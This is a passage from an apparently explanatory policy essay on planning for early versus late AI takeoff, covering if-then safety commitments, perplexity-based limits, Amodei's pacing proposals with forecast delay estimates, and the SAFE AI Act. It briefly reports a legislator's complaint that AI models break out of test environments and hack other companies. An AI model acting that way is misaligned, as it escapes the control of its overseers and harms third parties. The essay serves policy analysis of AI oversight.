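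The case for concentrating on early scenarios starts with those probabilities. Lifland and colleagues calculated in November that, if METR was right, AI was speeding up research about five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. There are also reasons to expect early work to reduce risk more. Few people do it, so each of them matters more. Many safety researchers work at or with the leading companies, and they could lose that access if governments take over AI development or if China takes the lead. And if AI turns out to be slow, the people who hurried will still have gained skills and built a research community, whereas people who planned for 2035 may have nothing useful ready if AI arrives in 2027.

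On the other hand, if the amount of money and the number of people devoted to the problem grow by 10% to 25% a year, both will be roughly two to six times as large after eight years. Slower progress may also give people time to use AI for safety research before it becomes dangerous.

These arguments support different choices for different people. A researcher who can start tomorrow at an AI company has good reason to work on the early scenarios. A foundation can't usefully spend tens of billions of dollars by 2027, because there aren't enough trained people to hire, so it has more reason to plan for about 2035. The November evidence should lead both to plan for earlier dates, but it is hardly strong enough for a foundation to cancel its doctoral scholarships.

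### If-then commitments and economic plans

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated precaution once AI reaches a stated ability. For example, a company may promise that if a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the company won't release it without much stronger safeguards. Several leading AI companies have published such commitments since 2023.

A commitment to add safeguards if tests find a dangerous ability is meant for the case where that ability arrives soon or unexpectedly. If progress is slow, the condition is never met and the company has only had to run the tests, so people with very different forecasts can agree to the same commitment. But the tests may be inconclusive. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, although it had not established that it had.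 Acting under that uncertainty makes false alarms more likely and late ones less likely, which is sensible if the precaution imposes little burden.

The obvious objection is that the company writes the condition, runs the test and judges the result. Sara Jacobs, a Democratic member of Congress, makes this objection in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). She complains that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies.

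Companies can also game a trigger. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed common limits, based partly on perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text), that developers would not cross until they pass a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the idea in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* but think other proposals are better. They point out that a company could surely build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text worse, so it could stay within the limit without being any safer. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't reflect improvements made after the first stage of training.

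Legislators have to decide how large a threat must be before the government can block an AI model. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), a draft bill that Anthropic circulated would have let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Such a high threshold makes false alarms rare, but a government that must demonstrate a threat of that size before acting will miss some of the cases it cares about most. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that the draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now.

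Economic planners can use scenarios in the same way. In 2023 the economist Anton Korinek described three in the International Monetary Fund's magazine. In the first, AI keeps helping workers much as earlier technology did. In the second, it matches people at all work within about 20 years, and in the third it does so within 5. A finance ministry could test its tax revenue, pensions and benefits against all three.

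Income support with a trigger is meant for the fast scenarios. The economists in the growth survey thought rapid progress unlikely, and even if it happened, they expected participation to fall only gradually. If the modal forecast is right, the government will have built a payment system it doesn't need. Opponents can fairly object that politicians will be tempted to switch it on before elections anyway, though a trigger written into law makes that harder. A plan with scenarios but no triggers costs even less, but a ministry can easily ignore it.

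### The pacing proposals of late 2026

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argued that AI companies must slow down so that safety work can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of AI development in general. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much stronger new model to help develop the next one.

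Anthropic also acted on its own, delaying the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It said it would observe a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the period could get longer over time.

Forecasters quickly estimated what these measures would do. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran AI Futures Project's takeoff model independently of Lifland in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). The table combines their results with those of Lifland and of Larsen and Dean.

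| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Training run six weeks later | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 126 days |
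| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| At most 15% of computing power for making AI more capable | The intelligence explosion | About a year |

The six-week delay has so little effect because Anthropic's research continued in the meantime. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher than the forecasting model's 2 to 3 days. The waiting periods have more effect because they slow the feedback loop, though companies can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. His estimate for the 60- to 90-day period is generous in assuming that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model. The waiting-period figures all come from one forecasting model, so their agreement isn't independent evidence.

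In September, Amodei had argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock point out that his proposal falls well short, since 126 days is only a sixth to a third of that. Larsen and Dean's cap on computing power would provide about a year. Their example company would have to cut the share spent on making AI more capable from 64% to 15%. They don't think a year would be enough either, and want governments to use it to set up something more lasting.

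Amodei says that Anthropic wanted the six-week pause mainly to improve its security and the model's alignment (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Nobody has estimated how much safer the pause will make the model, so the 2 to 3 days of delay measure only part of the benefit.

The chance of an early, fast takeoff justifies all these measures. Adding four months to a takeoff gives people a third more time to respond if it would have lasted one year, but only 3% more if it would have lasted twelve. If the modal economic forecast is right, the measures mostly delay ordinary benefits. Suppose AI adds one percentage point a year to growth, which is roughly what economists expect from rapid progress. A four-month delay then leaves output about 0.3% lower than it would have been, or $100 billion a year in a $30 trillion economy. That is a lot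 of money for a precaution, but far less than the share of output that would go to reducing a 1% risk of extinction in Jones's baseline model.

The harm from losing a lead is harder to estimate. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If China didn't slow down, a delay of 126 days would use up between a third and two-thirds of that lead. Amodei rejects a pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate a joint slowdown with China, because making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than any American lead. If the talks fail, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as the competition allows.

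Other critics find the plan too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the 14-day waiting period to slowing down to 85. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports several of the legal proposals but complains that Amodei offers little argument for his claim that careful work can make the risks very small. Opponents of regulation object that the plan goes too far. Amodei says people have accused Anthropic of hype and of regulatory capture, meaning seeking rules that would protect it from competitors. A waiting period could help the companies already in front, but it would also stop them from using their best model to pull further ahead.

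### The SAFE AI Act

The boldest attempt in Congress to deal with a fast takeoff is a draft of the SAFE AI Act, by Jacobs, the Democrat Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before each release of an advanced model, and the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, and is the only one of the three that directly addresses the speed of progress. It would let the regulator limit how fast a company's models may improve, or how much computing power and other inputs go into them, and require a set level of human oversight. In effect, the regulator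 could ban fully automated AI research.

Most of the bill works like an option. If progress is slow, the regulator never has to use its power over speed, and the main burdens are the evaluators, the paperwork and some delayed releases. The bill would also make developers liable, however fast progress is, for unintended actions that their models take against other people, which seems reasonable even if the economy never grows faster than 3%.

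The bill's weakness is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. Even if the president signed the bill in January 2027, the limits on speed would not apply until the middle of 2028. If AI research is fully automated in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, the emergency orders would be the only important part of the law in force at the time.

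The plan would then depend entirely on those orders, which work only if someone recognises the danger in time. Lifland expects bitter arguments over when to block a model, because the science of assessing these risks is so poor, but he would still rather the government decide than the companies. The sponsors could reduce the problem by bringing forward the cheap parts of the bill. Evaluators and incident reports would provide the signposts for an emergency order, and neither would cost much if AI progressed slowly.
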